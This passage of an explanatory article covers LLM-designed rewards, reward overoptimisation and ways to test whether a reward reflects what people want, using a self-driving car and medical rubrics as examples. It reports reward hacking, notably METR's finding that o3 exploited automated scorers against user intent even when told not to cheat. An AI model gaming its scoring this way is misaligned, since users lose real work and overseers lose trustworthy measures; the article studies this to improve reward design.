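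Li and colleagues then had another LLM improve the instructions for writing rubrics. In each round, it used the gap between the experts' and the model's scores, along with the expert sections that had scored badly, to propose a revision intended to raise the experts' scores relative to the model's. On papers kept aside for checking, the experts trailed by 4.2 points at the start and led by about 2.8 after five rounds. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy, and penalised sections that tried to summarise the whole paper.

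Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the sections and rubrics and did the marking throughout this search. It gave higher marks to its own work under the old criteria and to the experts' work under the new ones, so it could recognise disciplined writing all along. But it needed examples, and another model's analysis of them, to make disciplined writing a criterion.

The search was designed to put the experts ahead, so the reversal doesn't prove that the rubrics measure good writing. The search could have found some harmless habit that distinguishes people from LLMs. But the experts led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for the best-written papers and only 0.37 for the worst, and a test for human authorship alone would not explain that difference.

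Training on the rubrics also seemed to improve a model's writing. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's section to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, the count was 19 to 1. These tests were small and run by the people who developed the method, and the untrained model was not a strong baseline. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10. Li and colleagues suspect that the LLM marking the model's work during training was too weak a judge.

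The method also needs examples that people agree are good. Great novels and well-written papers are easy to find, but a designer who wants criteria for considerate driving would first have to decide whose driving to learn from.

### One principle instead of many criteria

Another option is to write hardly any criteria and let the model work out what follows from a general aim. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an LLM compares answers according to written principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model. Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced detailed principles with the single aim of doing what is best for humanity. They worded it in several ways, for example by asking which answer showed a preference for avoiding any harm to humanity.

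According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model behaved quite well and was better at detecting harmfulness than a model trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave the researchers better control over particular behaviour. These results are for models from 2023, but they complicate RubricBench's finding that LLMs did worst without any criteria.

The two findings may be compatible. In RubricBench, the judge without a rubric had to choose the answer that better followed the user's instructions, which draws attention away from whether the request was acceptable. On safety prompts, rubrics written by Gemini 3 Flash led to the right choice less than 30 per cent of the time, because the model tended to reward answers that supplied whatever the user requested. Accuracy rose to about 90 per cent with the experts' rubrics, which required a refusal where one was due.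 A principle about harm to humanity is vague, but it reminds the judge to consider harm. If that is the explanation, a model may need only a short prompt about what to consider before it can use what it knows.

The drawback is that nobody can read the criteria the model uses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that the model fills in the meaning of a general principle from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before people use the system. The car's designer could ask for driving that everyone on the road would be comfortable with. This might well cover the cyclist she forgot, but she would have to watch the car overtake cyclists to learn how much room the model treats as enough in her town.

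## What training does to a reward that only looks right

A reward can match people's ratings of ordinary behaviour and still produce driving they would hate, because training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. For example, penalising time spent close to a cyclist can teach the car to accelerate past.

### Ten ways to deal with a cyclist

Suppose an LLM writes a reward for the car that comes up behind a cyclist. The car starts with 10 points. It loses 4 points for every second it spends within a metre of the cyclist, and a quarter of a point for every second it falls behind schedule:

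r = 10 − 4n − d/4

Here n is the number of seconds near the cyclist and d the number of seconds lost. Both deductions are sensible. The table applies the formula to ten invented behaviours and adds the average rating, from 0 to 10, that residents might give each one:

| What the car does | n | d | Reward | Residents' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down, then passes in the empty opposite lane | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
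| Lets two oncoming cars go by, then does the same | 0 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Follows to the next junction and passes there | 0 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Moves out to pass but cuts back in too early | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Follows to the end of the street | 0 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Drives up to the back wheel, then passes widely | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds its speed and passes with 10 cm to spare | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Starts to pass, hesitates alongside and drops back | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
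| Stops until the cyclist is out of sight | 0 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Accelerates to 70 km/h and passes with 10 cm to spare | 0.5 | −4 | 9 | 0 |

The reward matches the residents' judgements exactly on nine behaviours. The tenth frightens everyone, but the car is near the cyclist for only half a second and arrives four seconds early. That behaviour therefore earns the highest reward in the table, and training selects it.

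The reward measures closeness in seconds, which works only when cars pass at ordinary speeds, and the car can increase its reward by changing its speed.

A test on recordings could easily miss the problem. If only one recording in 1,000 shows the tenth behaviour, the average error is 0.009 points. Once the car learns to behave this way on every trip, the average error is 9 points. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what people want and what the reward measures the *proxy gap*, and explain that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data used to build the reward, where the gap can be large. Errors in the other direction do less harm, because if the reward undervalued a good way to pass, the car would not use it.

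Even a very simple search shows the effect. Suppose an untrained car behaves in the tenth way once in 1,000 runs and in each of the other nine ways equally often. The designer records N runs and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. On average, the run she keeps scores as follows:

| Runs to choose from, N | Reward | Residents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
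| 10 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 2.9 |

A little selection nearly doubles the residents' rating, because the reward scores most behaviour correctly. More selection then lowers the rating while the reward keeps rising, so a designer who looked only at the reward would see steady progress.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training on a proxy reward past the point where a higher score still means better behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since thousands of human ratings would have been expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

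They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new policy π had moved from the initial one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_initial(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. If the car now always does something it used to do once in 1,000 runs, D is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-N sampling, D is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

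With d now standing for the square root of D, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the initial policy. α describes how fast real quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-N sampling would reach its largest improvement in gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5 and lose all of it by d = 5. The decline is more gradual under reinforcement learning because log d grows more slowly than d.

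Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

They link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise. A high score then comes partly from quality and partly from luck. If noise varies as much as quality does, only half of the improvement in score is real, but more optimisation never makes the answers worse. This kind of error mostly affects α.

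The gold score falls only if something else goes wrong. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may give high scores to answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues think β comes mostly from such failures on unfamiliar cases. The tenth row of the driving table shows a failure of this kind.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More comparisons helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies started out better and gained less, but their gold scores peaked after about the same divergence. Developers often reduce the reward as a policy moves away from its initial version. In these experiments, that penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

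The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests a remedy. If developers divide training into k stages and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one, the final gold score should rise by:

β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. It also leaves the loss from random noise as it was.

These results are now history, but later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is that it grows roughly in proportion to:

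√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. If K is too small for the data, training stops before the policy has learned all it can from the comparisons. If K is too large, the policy starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it fitted well. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. A simpler formula based on log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

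In both sets of experiments, the gold model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues note that this omits another source of error, the difference between the labels and what people really want. For example, people may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

### Training against a language model's judgement

Training against an LLM judge can also lead to overoptimisation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reason before they score with small judges that don't. Models trained against either kind eventually earned very high rewards, but their scores from a much larger judge that wasn't used in training peaked and then fell. Those scores fell very low for models trained against the non-reasoning judge. Models trained against the reasoning judge reached a higher peak and declined less.

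A model can learn to exploit an LLM judge without any cunning. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on school-level maths problems, using LLM judges that were given no marked examples. The judges were easy to exploit, and the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. Training only had to favour the mistakes that the judge tended to miss.

Close agreement with human labels on a small sample offers little protection against a flawed reward. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until the judge agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement was 51.9 per cent. A program meant to improve another model's prompt also learned to fill every explanation with words the judge scored highly, which raised the score without making the explanations more informative.

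### When the judge misapplies a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions, which should leave less room for this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well rubrics hold up under training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Either GPT-4o-mini, the weak marker, or GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one, marked its answers against a rubric. For comparison, three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against those rubrics, but their marks did not affect training.

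To isolate what the model was learning at each stage of training, the researchers looked at criteria for which it had just started to receive credit and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak marker, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. By the end, most of the newly earned points were for criteria that the answers didn't meet. With the strong marker, the share was between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards.

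The weak marker made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something the criterion required it to state, or was merely on the right topic.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong marker kept improving until the end of training.

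### When the rubric leaves something out

A strong marker doesn't help with anything the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong marker. The judges preferred the answers from after training for 85.8 per cent of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training for 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

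Their ratings for completeness, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 1.07 points, but those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

A likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, while only 8.6 per cent depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. It's easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. RubricBench also found that models often failed to think of the criteria that mattered most.

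Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar trade-off within the rubric, where the scores for some aspects of quality consistently fell as the total score rose. Training favoured whichever aspects had the most criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to comparing a rubric with experts' views. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored its answers against two sets of criteria. The first was HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. The second was written by practising doctors and not used in training, and it included whether an answer clearly tells someone to get emergency help.

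| | Detailed criteria | Doctors' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training | 32.1 | 26.0 |

The detailed score improved while the score on the doctors' criteria fell by more than half. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

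An LLM applied the doctors' criteria, and Mahmoud's judges were also LLMs, so neither study shows directly that patients or doctors would prefer the earlier answers. However, when two LLMs from different families compared medical answers without a rubric, they also chose the untrained model's answers more often, one of them in about two thirds of cases and the other in 94 per cent.

### Points that make up for a serious mistake

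*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the damage to how the reward adds up points. A correct decision about whether a baby needs emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to give it fluids, although the decision is much harder to get right. Training therefore gives the model little incentive to improve the decision when it can earn points by adding several reminders instead.

The incentive to mention relevant items without discussing them was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recomputed the reward. Adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, whereas deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording alone changed the reward by about one point.

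They then kept every criterion word for word but put the criteria into groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met all of them. If q is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it fails, the group's score is a product instead of a sum:

s = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_m

Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and an answer meets the two easy ones but gets the emergency decision wrong. Adding the criterion scores gives it two thirds of the points, while multiplying them gives it none.

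Grouping raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to where it had been before training. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Shorter answers raised it only to 27.1. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning, much as Gao and colleagues had found.

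None of the alternatives brought the score back to 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so a long answer can still earn more. Some of the shortfall may result from answers becoming more thorough, since the untrained model's were cautious and left out much of what the detailed criteria required.

Overoptimisation did not occur in every kind of task either. When the researchers trained models for tasks outside medicine, appropriateness scores fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. They have no firm explanation for the improvement. One possibility is that a writer can work extra material into a text, whereas medical answers tend to get longer by adding items to a list.

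### Knowing what people want and doing it

All these failures could come from a lack of knowledge. The car has no concept of a frightened cyclist, and the small medical models may lack the knowledge to identify which advice matters most. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gave models programming and research tasks that a computer scored. Some models, from more than one developer, raised their scores by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

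METR focused on OpenAI's o3. After the model proposed one such plan, the testers asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted.

On one task, METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, and this had almost no effect. o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs, including 14 of the 20 runs in which the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. o3 may have recognised the story as invented, so METR doesn't rule out that it would act differently if the stakes were real.

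This behaviour was rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set, though it may have missed some. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knows of only one case of a person doing anything similar.

METR suggests that o3 learned this in training, where exploiting a scorer would have earned it reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well, whether or not the model can tell that users would object. An LLM could look for cheating and deduct points when it finds any, but cheating that it misses would still earn reward, so training may produce cheating that is harder to detect. METR would rather use such a monitor to find faults in the scoring and repair them.

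A model's answer to a question about intentions is poor evidence of how it will act once it is being scored. A reward designer may find that an LLM that can tell what users want is a good judge of another agent's behaviour, but an agent with the same knowledge may still not do what users want.

### The dispute over what understanding proves

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started a dispute about how much this kind of knowledge is worth. Some researchers had long feared that human values were too complicated for people ever to write down. Barnett argues that GPT-4's good judgement of ordinary cases shows that this problem, often called value specification, is easier than they feared. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask how good it is, so he thinks something close to a function that rates outcomes by human values already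 exists.

His main targets were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before LLMs. They replied that they had never doubted that an AI could understand what people want, since a very capable AI would have to understand people to predict them. They doubted that anyone could make it act on that understanding.

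Part of the dispute is about what the three had meant in earlier writing, which no experiment can settle. The rest depends on premises of different kinds:

| Premise | Who relies on it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges ordinary cases well | Barnett | What a model knows |
| People can turn that judgement into a usable score | Barnett | Access to what a model knows |
| A capable AI will understand what people want anyway | Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares | What a model knows |
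| A score that is right in ordinary cases can fail when an AI maximises it | Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares | Extreme cases |
| An AI can understand what people want and pursue something else | Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares | What a trained system pursues |

The two sides largely agree about what models know. Barnett argues that people can now consult a fairly good account of human values, which earlier researchers could not, but he doesn't claim that GPT-4's judgement would make another AI share those values. Having such an account is an advance for the car's designer, who no longer has to think of everything herself. But she still has to ask the right questions, since models often leave out criteria that they could apply well.

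The rubric experiments partly support both sides on the premise about extreme cases. In Mahmoud's study, frontier models judging without a rubric detected that the answers had become worse, so the knowledge Barnett describes was available but the reward did not use it. Rewarding the models' overall judgement instead might not fix this. Nobody in that study trained a model against that judgement, so it could have gaps of its own. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge was given the rubric and produced one overall score, yet the trained model still did much worse on the doctors' criteria than it had before training. The models were small and the judges imperfect, so a better judge might remain reliable for longer.

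METR's results support the premise about what a trained system pursues, at least for some tasks. They don't refute Barnett, because the scorers that o3 exploited were ordinary programs, not an LLM's account of what people value.

Even a reward that is right about every case in training could leave this problem unsolved. Suppose a perfect judge scores the car, but every cyclist in the simulator wears a yellow vest. The car might learn to give cyclists plenty of room, or it might learn to keep away from yellow. Both policies would get full marks in training and would behave differently only on a real street, behind a cyclist in a grey coat.

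## How to test whether a reward reflects what people want

A reward can agree with people because it captures what they use to judge behaviour, or because it contains a plausible substitute that gives the same answers in familiar cases. Keeping away from yellow is a substitute for keeping away from cyclists. To tell the two apart, a designer has to find cases where their answers differ. Four tests can help, and each needs different material and overlooks different faults:

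| Test | What it needs | What it computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | People's ordering of recorded behaviour | How often the reward gives the same order | Behaviour that nobody recorded |
| Reward distance | A second reward that people trust | How closely the two rewards vary together | Faults outside the sampled situations |
| Controlled changes | Two versions that differ in one respect | Whether the reward changes as a person's judgement would | Changes that nobody thought to try |
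| Independent judges | A trained agent and people who didn't help design it | How often they prefer its behaviour | Rare events, and anything a recording doesn't show |

### Agreement about order

A designer can ask residents to put recordings of the car in order and check whether the reward gives the same order. Statisticians measure such agreement with Kendall's tau. If the reward and the residents agree on which recording is better in P pairs and disagree in Q pairs, and there are no ties, then:

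τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a version that allows for ties, tau-b, and call the result the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking.

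The ten ways of dealing with a cyclist make 45 pairs. One pair is tied in both rankings and is left out. The reward's ranking matches the residents' on 35 of the remaining pairs and differs on nine, all of which involve the car that accelerates past. The coefficient is therefore (35 − 9)/44, or 0.59. It would be 1 if no recording showed that car, and 0.995 if one recording in 1,000 did and the other nine behaviours were equally common.

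A better reward can also get a lower coefficient, because the coefficient gives every pair equal weight, while the result of training depends mostly on which behaviour the reward ranks first. Suppose another reward puts the residents' favourite first and the accelerating car last, but reverses the order of the behaviours they rank third to seventh. It gets ten pairs wrong and scores 24/44, or 0.55, yet training on it would still select the behaviour the residents like best.

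Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten and succeeds on the rest averages 4 points, so this reward, like most of those Knox and colleagues tested, ranks a car that sometimes crashes above a parked one. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is still 0.67. But if the car can't learn to drive more safely than that, the one wrong pair determines whether it learns to drive or to stay parked.

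The recordings therefore need to show very different behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting them from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test, coefficients from 12 runs correlated strongly with those from 1,200. However, they used Singh's small grid with the hungry and thirsty agent, where there are far fewer ways to behave than on a street.

Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for this agent. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficients. This shows that practitioners can make good use of a correct ranking. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficients came from the task's fitness formula, so the study doesn't test whether people can supply a correct ranking themselves.

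In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested rewards against one person's judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and 11 other practitioners tried to set the reward's eight weights to match those judgements. Six of them were shown the coefficient, which measures the match, and five weren't. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the target pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the second group's. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. A designer who does this needs new comparisons to test the reward, because it has already been fitted to the old ones.

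### Distance from a trusted reward

Designers usually check a reward by training an agent on it and watching the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward can look bad because training failed, and a bad one can look good because its mistakes don't matter in the test environment. For example, residents might prefer that a self-driving car pass a cyclist widely rather than wait behind, but wait rather than pass closely. If the reward ranks a close pass above waiting, the car will still pass widely on an empty street. It will squeeze past the cyclist only when oncoming traffic blocks the other lane.

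Gleave and colleagues instead compare two reward functions directly with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes differences that can't affect the best policy. A designer might add points when the car gets closer to its destination and deduct them when it moves away. Such a bonus has the form:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a number attached to each state, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the bonuses cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. EPIC cancels them by adjusting each reward:

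C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71 and opposite rewards 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much an agent trained perfectly on one reward can lose under the other, even in an environment with different dynamics. The guarantee holds only if the sample covers the steps that the best policies would take.

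They showed why this matters with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. On steps sampled from an expert's behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, compared with 0.1 for a reward learned from preferences. But agents trained on the learned reward performed almost as well as those trained on the true one, while agents trained on Mirage failed. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 when the sample mixed expert and random behaviour, because some of those runs reached the remote spot. Similarly, a sample of careful driving would contain no cars accelerating past cyclists, so it would not test how a reward scores that behaviour.

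The greater obstacle for the car's designer is that EPIC needs a reference reward. If she had a reward she trusted, she wouldn't need one from an LLM. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could use EPIC because its tasks had known goals. When there is no reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods and trusting larger groups more. That works less well for LLM-written rewards if the models make the same mistakes, as Strimling's models did about manners.

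Even with a reference reward, a large distance from it doesn't prove that a reward is bad. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC can give a distance above zero between two rewards that rank every policy identically. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), repeatedly revising rewards did not bring them closer to the benchmarks' own rewards. Distance was also almost unrelated to how well the agents did, with rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two sets of tasks. The sampled steps came from competent policies, so this test had the narrow coverage that Gleave and colleagues warn about.

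### Changing one thing at a time

A designer can test where a reward's apparent knowledge comes from by changing one part of the prompt at a time. Suppose the designer renames the variable "distance_to_cyclist" as "x7" but keeps its definition. A person would write much the same reward. If the LLM stops penalising small values of x7, it was relying on the name. The designer should ask for several rewards under each name, because an LLM can write different code from the same prompt. EPIC can then measure the distance between any two rewards, even if neither is right. Rewards written under different names should be no further apart than rewards written under the same name.

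The closest renaming experiments tested programs other than LLM-written rewards. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), LLMs wrote programs that model an environment. Performance fell when the researchers replaced meaningful names with less informative labels. A second method's performance fell less, and in some environments the vaguer labels helped, possibly because the original names were misleading. Removing the names may also not stop a model from recognising a public benchmark. The main method's output still mentioned MiniGrid, the collection of small grid worlds used in the test, in 48 of 50 runs.

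Misleading names make the test harder. *When Names Disappear* (2025) includes a function that adds numbers but is called "compute_max", to see whether LLMs follow the code or the name. A reward designer could give the car's forward sensor a name that suggests it points sideways. A careful programmer would notice from the code that the sensor can't measure the gap to a cyclist alongside.

Reversing a norm tests whether the LLM's answer depends on the situation or is a standard one. In some track races, for example, cyclists ride directly behind a motorcycle to shelter from the wind, so the motorcycle should stay close to them. The designer could describe such a race without saying how large the gap should be, since telling the LLM that it should be small would test only whether it follows instructions. If the LLM still penalises closeness, its reward for the street may also be a standard answer.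 Kwon's shuffled payoffs were a related check on whether GPT-3 was solving the games or recalling them.

A designer can also edit the behaviour instead of the prompt. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a test for written answers that adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer or removes it from the higher-scoring one, then checks whether the score moves as expected. *DynaCF* (2026) changes only surface features, such as formatting and length, and measures how far the margin between two answers moves and whether it changes sign:

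m = r(better) − r(worse)

The cyclist reward gives the slow, wide pass 8 and the close pass 2, a margin of 6. If the designer raises the speed of the close pass to 70 km/h and leaves the gap at 10 cm, its reward rises to 9 and the margin becomes −1. Residents would prefer the wide pass even more strongly, so the edit exposes the fault. But the designer has to think of changing the speed, and if she had thought of it earlier, she might have accounted for it in the reward.

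Another controlled change is to remove the human feedback, as in the REvolve and ICPL comparisons. A stricter test would keep the feedback but attach it to the wrong videos. If the rewards still improved just as much, the gain would have come from the extra rounds of revision, not from what people said.

### People who had no part in the design

People eventually have to judge the agent trained on a reward, however the designer arrived at it. The judges should be people who had no part in choosing the reward, as Hazra and colleagues' evaluators were. If the same people choose among 112 rewards and then assess the winner, its success partly reflects their own tastes and the particular recordings they saw. The designer is also a poor judge, because she knows what each term was meant to do and may read that intention into the car's driving.

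For the car, the judges should include cyclists, and some judges should ride in it instead of watching recordings.

Rare behaviour is the main difficulty. If the car frightens a cyclist on one trip in 1,000, judges who watch N typical trips will see no such event with probability:

(1 − 1/1,000)^N

This is 74 per cent for 300 trips and still 5 per cent for 3,000. Staging difficult encounters is more efficient. The designer can block the opposite lane, put a cyclist in a grey coat in front of the car, and show the judges what happens. As with the other tests, the result depends on which situations she thinks to include.

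### Treating the reward as evidence

No test finds every fault, so a designer may have to use a reward she doesn't fully trust. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer knows implicitly, and the use of LLMs starts from the same idea.

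In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, and forgets that it might encounter lava. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how much of each terrain the robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w* the ones she really wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

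P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a run ξ, and the average is over the runs of a robot that follows w̃ in training. A higher β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she wants any particular weights w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees her reward, and φ̃ is the average of the features in training. Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards she could have written would have done, judged by w.

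Training contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect the result. The robot therefore can't tell from Alice's reward whether she minds lava. For the same reason, a car can't tell from a reward written for streets where every cyclist wears yellow whether cyclists or yellow matter, so the car should be careful around both.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples several plausible sets of weights and chooses the run with the best worst case:

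ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ)

Suppose a close pass scores 1 point if the designer doesn't mind it and −9 if she does, and waiting scores 0. If the car estimates a 95 per cent chance that she doesn't mind, passing scores 0.5 points on average. The cautious car still waits, because it compares worst cases and passing could score −9.

The choice of zero can reverse the decision. If passing counts as 0 instead, waiting is worth −1 or 9, so its worst case is −1 and the "cautious" car passes, even though the rewards differ by the same amounts as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average features from training worked best in their tests.

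The robot reliably avoided lava in simple grids. It also avoided lava when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square, because some plausible rewards penalised the unfamiliar measurements. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a program that classified every square as a known type of terrain, because labelling lava as grass removes much of the evidence that it is new.

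Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. A cautious car might refuse to pass a harmless yellow skip. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the true one, so it can't make up for a missing sensor.

Inverse reward design's central assumption is that the designer chose a reward because of the behaviour it produced in training. This is roughly true of searches like Eureka's or REvolve's, which keep rewards on that basis, but not of an LLM that writes a reward in one attempt without seeing any behaviour. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are simple and random, whereas LLMs can leave out the same thing repeatedly.

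### Asking where rewards disagree

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. One way to choose the questions is to have an LLM write several rewards and look for behaviours that they rank differently. If eight rewards split four against four on which of two recordings is better, the user's answer rules out half of them. Three questions that each split the remaining rewards evenly could leave only one. A question on which all eight agree rules out either none or all of them.

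*APRICOT* (2024) applies this idea to a robot's uncertainty about its user's preferences. For each pair of candidate preferences, an LLM receives the plan that suits each one and the reward of both plans under both preferences, then writes a question to distinguish them. For the car, the rewards might be:

| Plan | Passenger in a hurry | Carsick passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, winding road | 9 | 2 |
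| Slower, straight road | 5 | 8 |

A wrong guess loses 4 points if the passenger is in a hurry and 6 if the passenger is carsick, so the car should ask which plan the passenger prefers. If the two plans earned nearly the same number of points under both preferences, the car could choose either one without asking.

Designers can also look for uncertainty within a single reward. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates which parts of LLM-written reward code are most uncertain and refines those first. A designer could use the same estimate to choose which term to ask people about.

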